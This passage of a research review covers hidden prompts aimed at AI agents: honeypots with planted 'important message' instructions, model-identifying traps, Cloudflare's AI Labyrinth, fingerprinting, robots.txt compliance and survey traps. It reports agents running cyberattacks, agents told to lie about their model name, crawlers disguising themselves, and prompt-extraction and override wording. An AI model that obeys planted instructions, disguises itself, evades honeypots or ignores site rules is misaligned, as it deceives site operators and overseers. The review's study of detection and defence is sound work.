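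Models remarked on the injection in 838 runs, about ten times as often as they obeyed it. Closed-source models remarked on it in a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. These remarks are a drawback for site operators, because an answer that mentions the injection reveals the defence to the agent's operator.

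### Why these rates don't compare with KILLBENCH's

The best halt rate in KILLBENCH was 98%, while Khodayari and colleagues measured 1.6%. The two tests differ in nearly every respect, so the rates don't show that prompts on real websites are about sixty times weaker than laboratory prompts.

Lee and colleagues tested text intended to halt an agent, some of which an algorithm had optimised, while the 100 prompts in the summarising test came from the whole collection, including pranks and advertising. The 1.6% figure is therefore not a success rate for defensive prompts. It is not the rate for a typical page either, because a joke that appears once on the web was as likely to be selected as a template with thousands of copies.

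The task differs too, and this may matter most. A request for a summary gives a model no reason to stop, whereas KILLBENCH's agents had harmful jobs, such as scanning a site for security holes. A prompt that points out the harm can trigger the model's safety training, which probably raises KILLBENCH's rates. However, the study by Khodayari and colleagues counts a model as complying if it ends its summary with the word "meow", a much smaller change than giving up a job halfway through.

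The two studies measured different outcomes because their tasks differed. Khodayari and colleagues judged the text of a single answer from models that had no tools. Lee and colleagues recorded whether a multi-step run halted, in a set-up that ruled out delivery failures. The studies also used mostly different kinds of models. The summarising test leaned towards open models, some of them very small, while KILLBENCH varied the agent's set-up and included one agent running on a model whose safety training had been removed.

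For a fair comparison, somebody could put the published defensive strings into KILLBENCH's pages and run the same agents against them and against the optimised prompts. This would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

### What the security companies saw

Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint published their own findings in the spring of 2026. All three were looking for attacks on users, so defensive prompts appear in their reports mostly as a side issue.

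Google searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages for known phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent and by whether the text fitted the surrounding page, and people checked the results. One of Google's categories is deterring AI agents, and it reports many examples of simple requests not to crawl a site. It gives no count for any category, only a 32% rise in malicious prompts between November 2025 and February 2026, without the numbers behind it. Google lists deterrence separately from the malicious categories, so this figure doesn't show whether defensive prompts are spreading.

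Unit 42 drew on data collected by its company's security products. It describes 12 cases and gives percentages without totals. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 found 37.8% of prompts in plain view, compared with 1.5% in the collection of Khodayari and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from where each group looked, because Unit 42's list of hiding places doesn't include headers. Unit 42 rates harmless anti-scraping text as low severity, and prompts that make an assistant refuse to process a page as medium. Its article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it reproduces.

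*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten prompts that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One hidden notice says that the copyright owner has forbidden any response based on the page, and proposes a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes this as a denial-of-service attack on the AI's user, while Khodayari and colleagues would probably class it as data protection. The label depends on whether the reader sides with the person who wants a summary or the person who wrote the page.

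These collections also overlap, so they can't serve as independent estimates of how common the practice is. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42's report and the study by Khodayari and colleagues both include a request to print "cabbage" five million times.

Later findings don't settle the trend either. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, the research group Signals Corps found almost 8,000 sites that send headers addressed to AI systems in 217 million responses from a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues had found header prompts on 1,648 hosts in a much larger sample. But Signals Corps counted every header addressed to AI, including those that don't try to manipulate a model, so the higher number doesn't establish growth. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets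 AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushes agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

None of the three spring reports measured what the prompts did to agents that visited the pages. Sewani writes that in every case the agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but he documents only the prompts, not any agent that acted on one. Unit 42 is more cautious, saying it knows of no confirmed case in which its main example, a scam page written to fool automated advertising reviewers, succeeded against a reviewer in use. Forcepoint later ran a measured test, which Gibney describes in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. It targeted a single email summariser without safeguards in Forcepoint's own laboratory, so it shows that an unprotected system can fail but not how other people's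 agents behave on websites.

A crawl cannot show whether agents obey hidden prompts, because it records what a server sends and not what other visitors do next. The operators of the 18 honeypot hosts can detect obedience in their logs, since an agent that follows one of their prompts sends a request to an address they chose.

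## Palisade Research's honeypot: hidden instructions on live servers

In late 2024 Palisade Research put decoy servers on the public internet and planted instructions in them to find AI agents among the attackers. The decoys imitated SSH servers rather than websites. Administrators use SSH to log in to a machine remotely and run commands, and automated attackers constantly try to guess the passwords. Because the planted text was meant to expose agents rather than stop them, the test can show whether any real agent obeys a defensive prompt, but not whether obedience prevents harm.

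### Ten addresses and an invented command

For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) ran a modified version of Cowrie, an open-source SSH honeypot, on 10 internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they made the decoys searchable on Shodan and Censys and pointed sensitive-looking domain names at them, including one that resembled an Israeli government defence site.

The text for language models appeared in the banner shown when someone connects, the output of common commands, and some of the files. The banner carried an "important message" from "Sam" to "LLM", asking the model to return the command "cat8193" before continuing its task. The output of *uname*, which prints the system's name and version, mentioned a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. Visitors who typed that command correctly received a request for a poem about their original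 purpose on the server. A model that wrote the poem might reveal its operator's instructions.

Reworr and Volkov chose the wording by testing it on their own GPT-4o hacking agents. Telling an agent to ignore all previous instructions worked less well than the "important message" style, taken from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Requests to reveal the agent's instructions succeeded less often, so the honeypot made them only after a visitor had obeyed a simpler request.

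### Two checks for three kinds of visitor

The honeypot uses planted text to tell language models apart from scripted bots, and response time to tell them apart from people.

| Visitor | Obeys the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | No, because it cannot interpret the request | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Sometimes | Assumed to |

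Response time alone would not distinguish AI agents from other bots, because most bots in the live traffic also replied in under 1.7 seconds. Palisade Research therefore counts a session as a potential agent if the visitor follows the hidden instructions, and as a confirmed agent if it also replies quickly.

Reworr and Volkov describe two detections. One visitor obeyed the "important message" with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its instructions. The other also obeyed, but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think the second visitor was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions, but they don't rule out a slow agent. An agent whose operator approves each command would look much the same.

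The 1.7-second limit came from GPT-4o agents and probably doesn't suit newer ones. Pasquini and colleagues print the log of a 2026 agent that took three to nine seconds between submitted texts while attacking one of their decoys. It was writing short paragraphs, which takes longer than typing a command, but an agent at that pace would count only as "potential" in Palisade's scheme.

### One flag per million attempts

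Over about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's write-up, uses a slightly earlier count with 7 potential agents, only one confirmed.

A base rate this low makes detection hard. Suppose that the 8 were real agents, and that another check, such as a classifier of typing patterns, caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other attempts:

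8,130,731 × 0.0001 ≈ 813 false flags

8 ÷ (8 + 813) ≈ 1% of flags correct

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the check must wrongly flag no more than about one in a million attempts. Palisade's planted text meets that standard because a scripted bot has almost no chance of typing an invented command by accident. Even if all 8 flags were mistakes, the error rate would be only one in a million. But the 8 flagged attempts could still have come from people.

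Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that honeypots produce almost no false positives because they have no legitimate users. This holds for detecting suspicious visitors, but the base rate matters when judging whether a suspicious visitor is an AI agent.

The ratio is also based on attempts rather than attackers. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard lists 156,368 attempts from a single address, so the share of attackers who used an agent could be well above one in a million.

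### Agents that read the text and ignored it

An agent that received the text and carried on with its attack left the same trace as a scripted bot. The count of 8 is therefore the product of three unknowns:

agents flagged = agents present × P(delivery) × P(compliance, given delivery)

If every agent received the text and 10% obeyed, there were about 80 agents. If 1% obeyed, there were about 800, still only one attempt in 10,000. If agents made 1% of all attempts, only about one agent in 10,000 received the text and obeyed it. That seems unlikely for the models of late 2024, so agents were probably rare on these servers, though nobody can say how rare. The write-up leaves measuring the method's precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of agents it catches) to future work.

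Some agents may also have left before they reached most of the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed telltale signs, and 19% of the time without the list. Cowrie is open source, but Reworr and Volkov had changed its default users and outputs to make it harder to recognise. Reworr and Volkov also note that attackers with sophisticated tools may choose better-defended targets than an exposed SSH server, and that their method does not look for people who use AI for only part of an attack.

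### The count stopped at 14

| Date of the count | Attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents | Attempts per potential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated | 1.0 million |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 1.2 million |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 | 1.5 million |

The December figures come from the dashboard, and the last row comes from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. At the rate up to December, the next 4.4 million attempts should have included about four more potential agents, but they included none.

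The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so they are not 14 separate attackers. Two addresses that differ only in their last number account for six of the detections. The three confirmed detections each came from a different address.

Over the same period, evidence of agents in real attacks grew. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, and judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The agent did 80–90% of the work. The security company Sysdig later documented what it calls the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. According to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, Sysdig reached that conclusion without any planted text. After a failed login, the attacker found the fault, rewrote its code and logged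 in within 31 seconds, and its code contained plain-English notes explaining each step. Sysdig judged the speed against the difficulty of the repair, which is a better test than a fixed time limit for every reply.

Agents were therefore attacking real systems while Palisade's count stayed flat. They may have picked particular targets instead of trying random SSH servers, or newer models may have recognised the planted text and ignored it. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right or to conclude that agents became rarer, and by 2026 it had little value as a measure of how common they were.

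### Live tests on websites

In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) used his personal website instead of a decoy. For 11 days in April 2026, his pages carried one of three hidden prompts in white text one pixel high. Each prompt instructed the visiting agent to request a specific web address and include the prompt's number and the agent's name. He counted 48 outside requests, of which 11 included the prompt's number and none included both the number and a name.

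A visitor identifying itself as GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, sent the number but left the name blank or returned the literal placeholder "{agent-name}". Monperrus thinks it followed the instruction but couldn't fill in the name. But a crawler that collects anything resembling a web address might do the same, which is how he explains why ByteDance's Bytespider copied stray punctuation along with the address. One visitor identifying itself as Baidu's crawler gave a name, "claude", but not the prompt's number. Visitors can also send a false crawler name. The test therefore found no clear case of obedience. Palisade's question about the president is a less ambiguous test. The experiment ended early because someone reported the hidden text to the company hosting the site as a policy violation.

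A decoy web server built with the open-source framework Beelzebub also hid prompts in its pages. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* reports that the server received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, an anonymity network. The researcher concluded that an AI agent had sent them, because the visitor switched between tools, found fake credentials in HTML comments and changed its strategy partway through. This behaviour doesn't show that the visitor obeyed the hidden prompts. Many people share a Tor exit node, so the 58 requests may not all have come from one visitor.

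The security company NebuSec has recorded visits from ARTEX, the attack framework that Roh and colleagues used in their tests. *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes NebuSec's web decoys, which contain booby-trapped files that run the defender's code on the attacker's machine when an agent handles them. Like the more aggressive mode of Mantis, this is a counterattack, but it does not need the model to obey an instruction. In the laboratory it worked in 33 of 36 runs, while direct prompt injection worked in none of 8.

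NebuSec put the decoys on its own website on 15 November 2026. On 30 November it observed ARTEX and a second, unnamed framework there, and verified five sessions in which NebuSec's code ran on the attackers' side. These sessions are stronger evidence than a response time, because code running inside the attacker's environment can reveal what that environment is. NebuSec cannot calculate a rate from them, because it cannot know how many other agents visited and left the files alone.

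### A decoy that receives the attacker's whole prompt

Symantec set up a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI model rather than a target machine. Some attackers look for such models to run their agents at someone else's expense. In the summer of 2026, one group connected its attack agent to the decoy and sent it everything a real model would have received. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that this included about 74 tool definitions and an instruction to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

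Because the decoy stood in for the model, the operators sent it their instructions without any injected text. The method reaches only agents whose operators steal access to models. Symantec logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the decoy did not execute the attacker's tools. It therefore recorded the agent's plan but could not show how well the plan would have worked.

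### Identifying the model without an injected command

In the traps that Pasquini and colleagues present in *Say Shibboleth* (November 2026), an agent reveals something about itself while getting what the decoy offers, so the traps need no planted instruction. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word gave away their origin. The defender looks for three kinds of evidence.

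- **The name the agent gives.** One decoy imitates an MCP server, which connects AI agents to outside tools. It opens a session only if the visitor names its model in a field that looks like part of the protocol. Agents often give false names, mostly those of retired models, so the decoy refuses names on a list of common fakes and the defender accepts the first valid one.
- **The way it writes.** The decoy then asks for short texts such as a log entry or a risk assessment. A classifier compares their sequences of two to five characters with samples from known models.
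- **The way its harness works.** Another decoy leaks three passwords or tokens in different formats. Some harnesses mask certain formats before the model receives them, so the form in which a credential comes back helps to identify the harness. The decoy also holds a request open for 150 seconds to find out when the harness gives up.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack task, using three main harnesses, plus Claude Code for one of the models. On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, the combined method identified the model in 90–92% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy stayed in that range when the classifier had no training samples from the harness or kind of task being tested. In a separate test with four harnesses, the method identified the harness in 92% of runs. However, Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude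 Code, so that part of the test could not distinguish the model's habits from the harness's.

Most of the accuracy comes from the names. Writing style alone identified the model in only 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other. An adaptive operator can tell an agent to lie, and Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models:

| Evidence used | Ordinary agents | Agents told to give a false name |
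|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Both, trusting any valid name | 100% | 8% |
| Both, trusting only names of models with writing samples on file | 100% | 79% |

The last row is probably optimistic. All three false names belonged to models without samples on file, so the rule discarded them automatically. An agent that claimed to be one of the other models on file would get past the rule. The agents also were not told to disguise their writing.

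Pasquini and colleagues also compared the MCP decoy with a planted instruction in the "important message" style that Palisade had used. Five models attacked each version three times. The decoy that required a name obtained the correct one in 14 of 15 runs, while the two versions with planted instructions obtained it in none of 30. Every agent that saw the planted text recognised it as a prompt injection, and 12 of 21 went on to call the server a honeypot or trap. The total of 21 excludes runs in which the agent discovered the trap from the test machine's name. The agents kept attacking but told their operators.

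This result helps explain why Palisade's count may have stopped growing, but it doesn't prove that planted text no longer detects agents. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the text, with empty or false contents. Palisade counts any visitor that types the requested command as a potential agent, so it might have flagged some of these agents.

The 92% figure measures how well the method told AI agents apart, not how well it detected them, because the tests included no scripted bots or people. Pasquini and colleagues have begun a small deployment on the internet, which recorded real attack attempts, but they give no counts and call the findings sparse. In one attempt, the decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination they had not tested. Only the attacker's operator could confirm that identification.

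## Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth and the problem of identifying agents

The groups in the last section each ran their decoys on a few servers, while Cloudflare can offer a decoy to a large part of the web. It relays visitors' requests to its customers' websites, filters the traffic and sells protection against bots. About 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, according to a count cited by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

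In March 2025 Cloudflare released AI Labyrinth, a decoy that any customer can switch on, including those on the free plan. It mainly targets crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Unlike a defensive prompt, AI Labyrinth contains no instructions for a model to obey, but its builders also had to work out which visitors should receive it.

### Links that only a bot would follow

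Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains how the system works.

1. Cloudflare generates the decoy pages in advance with an open-source language model. The pages contain true statements about science that have nothing to do with the customer's site, because Cloudflare did not want to add false information to the web.
2. When Cloudflare suspects a visitor of crawling without permission, it inserts links to the decoy pages into the customer's real page. Styling hides the links from people, and tags on the decoy pages keep them out of search engines.
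3. A crawler that follows the links wastes time and computing power on useless text. Cloudflare chose this over blocking because a blocked crawler's operator notices and changes tactics.
4. Cloudflare records who followed the links, on the reasoning that no person would click four levels deep into such pages. It adds these visitors to its list of bad bots and uses the records to train the models that detect bots for its other customers.

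The links also carry a "nofollow" tag, which asks crawlers not to follow them. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, bots that respect such requests will ignore the maze. A visitor inside the maze has therefore followed a link that people cannot see, despite the request not to follow it.

### No catch rate and no error rate

The announcement and documentation give no figures for the maze itself, so they don't show how many crawlers enter, how far they go, what resources they use, or whether protected sites lose less content. Cloudflare says it has "high confidence" that visitors who follow the links are automated, but gives no false positive rate. The claim is plausible, since people using ordinary browsers are unlikely to follow the links. Following them is weaker evidence of bad intent, because a link checker or an archiving tool that ignores "nofollow" would also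 enter the maze.

Cloudflare shows the links only to visitors it already suspects. This protects ordinary visitors, but AI Labyrinth cannot catch a crawler that passes for a person. Fayolle and colleagues did not test AI Labyrinth, because it does not aim to block bots, but they tested two other Cloudflare products together, Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots. Three simple download tools got through, even though their requests correctly identified them. The researchers concluded that Bot Fight Mode blocks only traffic from known data centres, whereas their requests came from university addresses. AI Labyrinth may use other signals to decide which visitors are suspicious.

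Cloudflare also concedes that bots now look for hidden links and that the first version's decoy pages do not always fit the structure of the surrounding site.

### What carries over to defensive prompts

A site operator could likewise serve a defensive prompt only to suspicious visitors. Benign agents and people would rarely receive it, and an agent operator checking the page in an ordinary browser would not find it. The site operator could also put the prompt on pages that robots.txt disallows, so that only visitors who disregard the file would see it.

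Any program that follows links can enter the maze, so entering it shows that a visitor is automated but not that it uses a language model. Palisade's invented command could distinguish language models from other automated programs. AI Labyrinth does not rely on agents obeying text in a page, so its success is not evidence of whether they do.

Getting a maze or a defensive prompt to an agent remains a problem. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put coded pages on two of their own websites, asked the AI services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them, and logged the requests that followed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question. A service that fetches one page and leaves will never enter a maze, although it could still receive a defensive prompt on that page.

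A hidden prompt's place on the page can determine whether a model receives it. None of the three services returned text that the researchers placed in JSON-LD, a common form of structured data. Any hidden prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found in this format would probably never reach these services' models. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of long pages, so it would miss a prompt at the bottom.

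### How a site recognises a visitor

The simplest evidence of what a visitor is comes from the user-agent string, a line in each request in which the visitor's software names itself, but the sender can write anything there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found six that present themselves as Chrome and connect from home or local addresses. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher posed as Safari or Chrome on a Mac.

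The visitor's IP address is harder to fake, because the server's reply has to reach it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used IP addresses to look for impostors. They found that 99.62% of visits under the name of Google's crawler came from one Google network, so they treated the rest as suspicious. By this rule, 33 of 9,103 visits under Google's name and 381 of 15,132 under the name of Baidu's crawler may have been fake. The true numbers are probably higher, because the university that hosted the sites had already filtered out some impostors.

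IP addresses don't identify an agent whose operator rents them from home internet connections. xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of those networks by hand, only 38 belonged to hosting companies. They could still attribute every page request because the web addresses they gave each service contained a tag that no other service received.

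Site operators can also examine the technical traces visitors leave, known as fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues built test sites with different defences and, in early 2026, sent 12 tools to them, six of them AI agents. They then trained a classifier to identify the tool, or recognise a human visitor, from a single visit.

| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Options offered when opening the encrypted connection | 45% |
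| IP address and network | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser details such as screen size, permissions and processor cores | 93% |
| Everything combined | 99% |

ChatGPT Agent stood out because it always reported the same unusual screen size, 1280 × 960. Some settings meant to disguise an agent made it easier to spot. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, reported a permission setting that does not exist in real browsers.

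The 99% figure would probably not hold on a public site. The human visits all came from the researchers, on two Linux laptops, and the classifier was trained and tested on visits from the same machines. Also, if one visit in a thousand came from an agent and the classifier wrongly labelled 0.7% of human visits as agents, it would flag about seven human visits for every agent visit.

Recognising an agent also does not necessarily stop it. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence in the study, including two kinds of CAPTCHA. To identify agents, site operators can also use evidence from behaviour, such as following hidden links, or from the style of an agent's answers, as in the traps by Pasquini and colleagues.

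### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is meant to let websites verify an agent's identity instead of guessing it. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request, and the site, or a company like Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature against the published key. An impostor that copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

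Few agents signed their requests in 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published that February, found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 products that did. Of the six agents Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers. Cloudflare runs a programme that recognises signed agents, and its *Building an open Agentic Internet* lists Web Bot Auth among the open standards the company builds on. The signing method is an established standard, but in November 2026 Chen and colleagues still described the work on applying it to agents as emerging.

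Agent developers have little reason to hurry to adopt request signing. ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, got stuck at Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed without signing theirs. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers prevented a quick check, but they don't establish that the signature was the cause.

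*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can also use an agent's authenticated identity, so a valid signature does not show that a language model is acting. The signature identifies the company behind the agent, not the agent operator who set the task, and someone could use a signed agent to harvest addresses. Agent operators with bad intentions can also leave their agents unsigned. Signatures are therefore most useful for letting known agents through, which would reduce false positives, but they cannot sort unsigned visitors into people, honest agents and harmful agents.

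### Do AI crawlers and agents obey robots.txt?

A visitor that identifies itself honestly may still ignore the site's rules. AI companies use different bots to collect training data, build search indexes, and fetch pages that users have just asked about. Most robots.txt files don't distinguish between them. In the sample studied in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of the files contained only general rules for all bots.

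Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled experiment among the studies here on whether bots obey robots.txt. They recorded traffic to 36 university websites over 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 bots by name. On one busy site they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version allowed almost everything, the second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed access to only one folder, and the fourth banned all pages. Eight search bots were exempt from the last two versions' restrictions.

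| Bot | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one folder | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches for users) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

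Averaged over all categories of bot, obedience fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the full ban. These are percentages of requests or, for the delay, of the gaps between requests. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to follow stricter rules. Part of the difference, however, arises because many bots already waited 30 seconds or more before the delay rule existed.

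The score for the full ban is also imperfect. It is the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file still open, so a bot that copied pages could raise its score by requesting robots.txt more often. The experiment covered one site, and the rules changed in a fixed order, so a company that altered its bot during those weeks for other reasons would appear to be reacting to the file. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots changed their behaviour so sharply under the ban that chance is an unlikely explanation, while PerplexityBot's showed no significant change.

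Results like these go out of date quickly. When Chen and colleagues ran their tests between September and November 2026, ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. OpenAI now states that the file's rules "may not apply" to fetches that a person starts. Anthropic makes no such exception, and for 99.9% of page requests its fetcher had read the file within the previous hour. The researchers could not attribute any request for the file to xAI, but they would have had difficulty recognising its disguised fetcher because robots.txt has a fixed address that cannot carry a tag.

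Chen and colleagues summarise this by writing that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test supports a narrower claim because their robots.txt file allowed everything. The test shows which services read the rules, and a service that doesn't read them is unlikely to follow them. It does not show that Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

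In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers to get around site operators' bans. Customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they blocked its declared bots. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity about them. It reported that Perplexity answered with details from the sites. Cloudflare wrote that when a site blocked the declared bots, requests arrived disguised as Chrome on a Mac, from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated that there were three to six million of these disguised requests a day, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped.

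Perplexity dismissed the post as a sales pitch and denied that the disguised bot was its own. It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's, and that it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling. On this view, an assistant acting for a person should have the same access as that person. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity involves a similar question.

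Cloudflare and Perplexity were partly arguing about different evidence. Cloudflare's test domains are good evidence that Perplexity's product could obtain pages that robots.txt disallowed, because hardly anyone else knew the domains existed. The daily total is much less certain. It depends on Cloudflare's fingerprinting, which outsiders cannot check, and Cloudflare sells the blocking that its post recommends. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, which ended months before the dispute, gives Cloudflare some independent support, since four in five of PerplexityBot's requests under the full ban went to forbidden pages. But those requests came under Perplexity's own name, so they are evidence that it disobeyed robots.txt but not that it disguised its crawler.

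### How much traffic comes from AI

Academic measurements of traffic are few and local. On the university sites that Kim and colleagues studied, ChatGPT-User made 0.40% of all visits, GPTBot 0.16% and ClaudeBot 0.09%. Two search crawlers, YisouSpider and Applebot, together made 31%. These counts include only bots that gave a recognisable name, so they exclude every agent that passes for a browser.

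Larger figures come from companies that sell bot protection, and they don't agree. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare dates the moment when bots overtook people to June 2026, with bots making 57.5% of requests for web pages. Thales, a French security company, puts it in 2023. Even figures based on Cloudflare's data are hard to combine. Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, used them to put automated traffic at 30.5% of all web traffic in the first quarter of 2026, and AI crawlers at 21.8% of that:

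0.305 × 0.218 ≈ 6.6% of all traffic

A jump from 30.5% to 57.5% within months more likely reflects a different way of counting than a sudden increase in bots. Cloudflare reported in March 2025 that AI crawlers made just under 1% of requests, but differences in counting may also distort comparisons with that figure.

Most of this activity is not agents carrying out tasks. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare saw in June 2026 were for AI training. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 and that agent traffic grew fastest but remained a tiny share of the total. Harmful agents must make up an even smaller share.

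Visits also undercount how often models use a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and reuse them for other customers, so the site may log one visit for many answers. A defensive prompt meant for one visitor could therefore reach the model when it answers someone else. Even if the site operator deleted the prompt, OpenAI's service could keep using the old page for about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more.

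## Hidden instructions in online surveys and peer review

A visitor to an ordinary website leaves little more than log entries, so Cloudflare and others have to guess whether it was an AI agent. Survey respondents and peer reviewers submit text, so whoever writes the questionnaire or sends out the paper can hide an instruction in it to use an unusual word or phrase, then search the responses for that wording.

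### Traps in questionnaires

Many researchers recruit paid respondents through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Respondents can avoid the work by pasting the questions into a chatbot or having an AI agent complete the whole survey. When they use an agent, the respondent is the agent operator and the researcher is the site operator.

Wang, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys from ChatGPT through Prompt Injection* that instructions planted in survey questions detected AI-generated answers with more than 98% effectiveness. A first version of their paper circulated in 2023, so the figure probably describes models that are now old.

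Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested newer agents on a complete questionnaire about attitudes to AI, which they had already given to 3,242 people in the United States. In January and February 2026, nine agents completed it 40 times each. The researchers instructed the agents to pose as a person of a given age and gender and to ignore embedded commands, as an operator might if they expected traps but didn't know which ones.

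The survey contained six hidden instructions and an invisible checkbox labelled "Please confirm that you have read this." Three of the instructions asked for planted content, such as a remark about dark chocolate. The other three asked any "bot or LLM" to copy out its prompt. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) had recommended both types, on the expectation that simple models would insert planted content and advanced models would leak their prompts.

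| Hidden item | Five agents using Nanobrowser | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Near-white text: write about dark chocolate | 0% | 1 run in 160 |
| Text off the edge of the page: write about smoked paprika | 0% | 0% |
| Text in a box too small to show it: name mango | 100% | 0% |
| Three requests to copy out the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible checkbox | 71% | 44% |

Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension, gives a model the page's DOM but no screenshots. Two of the five agents that used it ran on commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they followed the mango instruction as reliably as the three on open models. The harness therefore probably mattered more than the model. The four commercial agents, which included Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's agent, used screenshots as well as HTML.

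It is less clear why the mango instruction worked and the other two requests for planted content failed, because the three differed in hiding place, wording and question. The mango instruction sat beside a request for general feedback, where a remark about ice cream may seem less out of place than in an answer about what "artificial intelligence" brings to mind.

The fall from 98% to one successful instruction out of six suggests that newer agents are harder to catch, but the two studies used different wording and set-ups. None of these studies ran the same instruction on successive generations of models. *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* reports that hidden questions had no effect on OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent. Operator works from screenshots, so the hidden questions probably never reached the model.

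### Catches among real respondents

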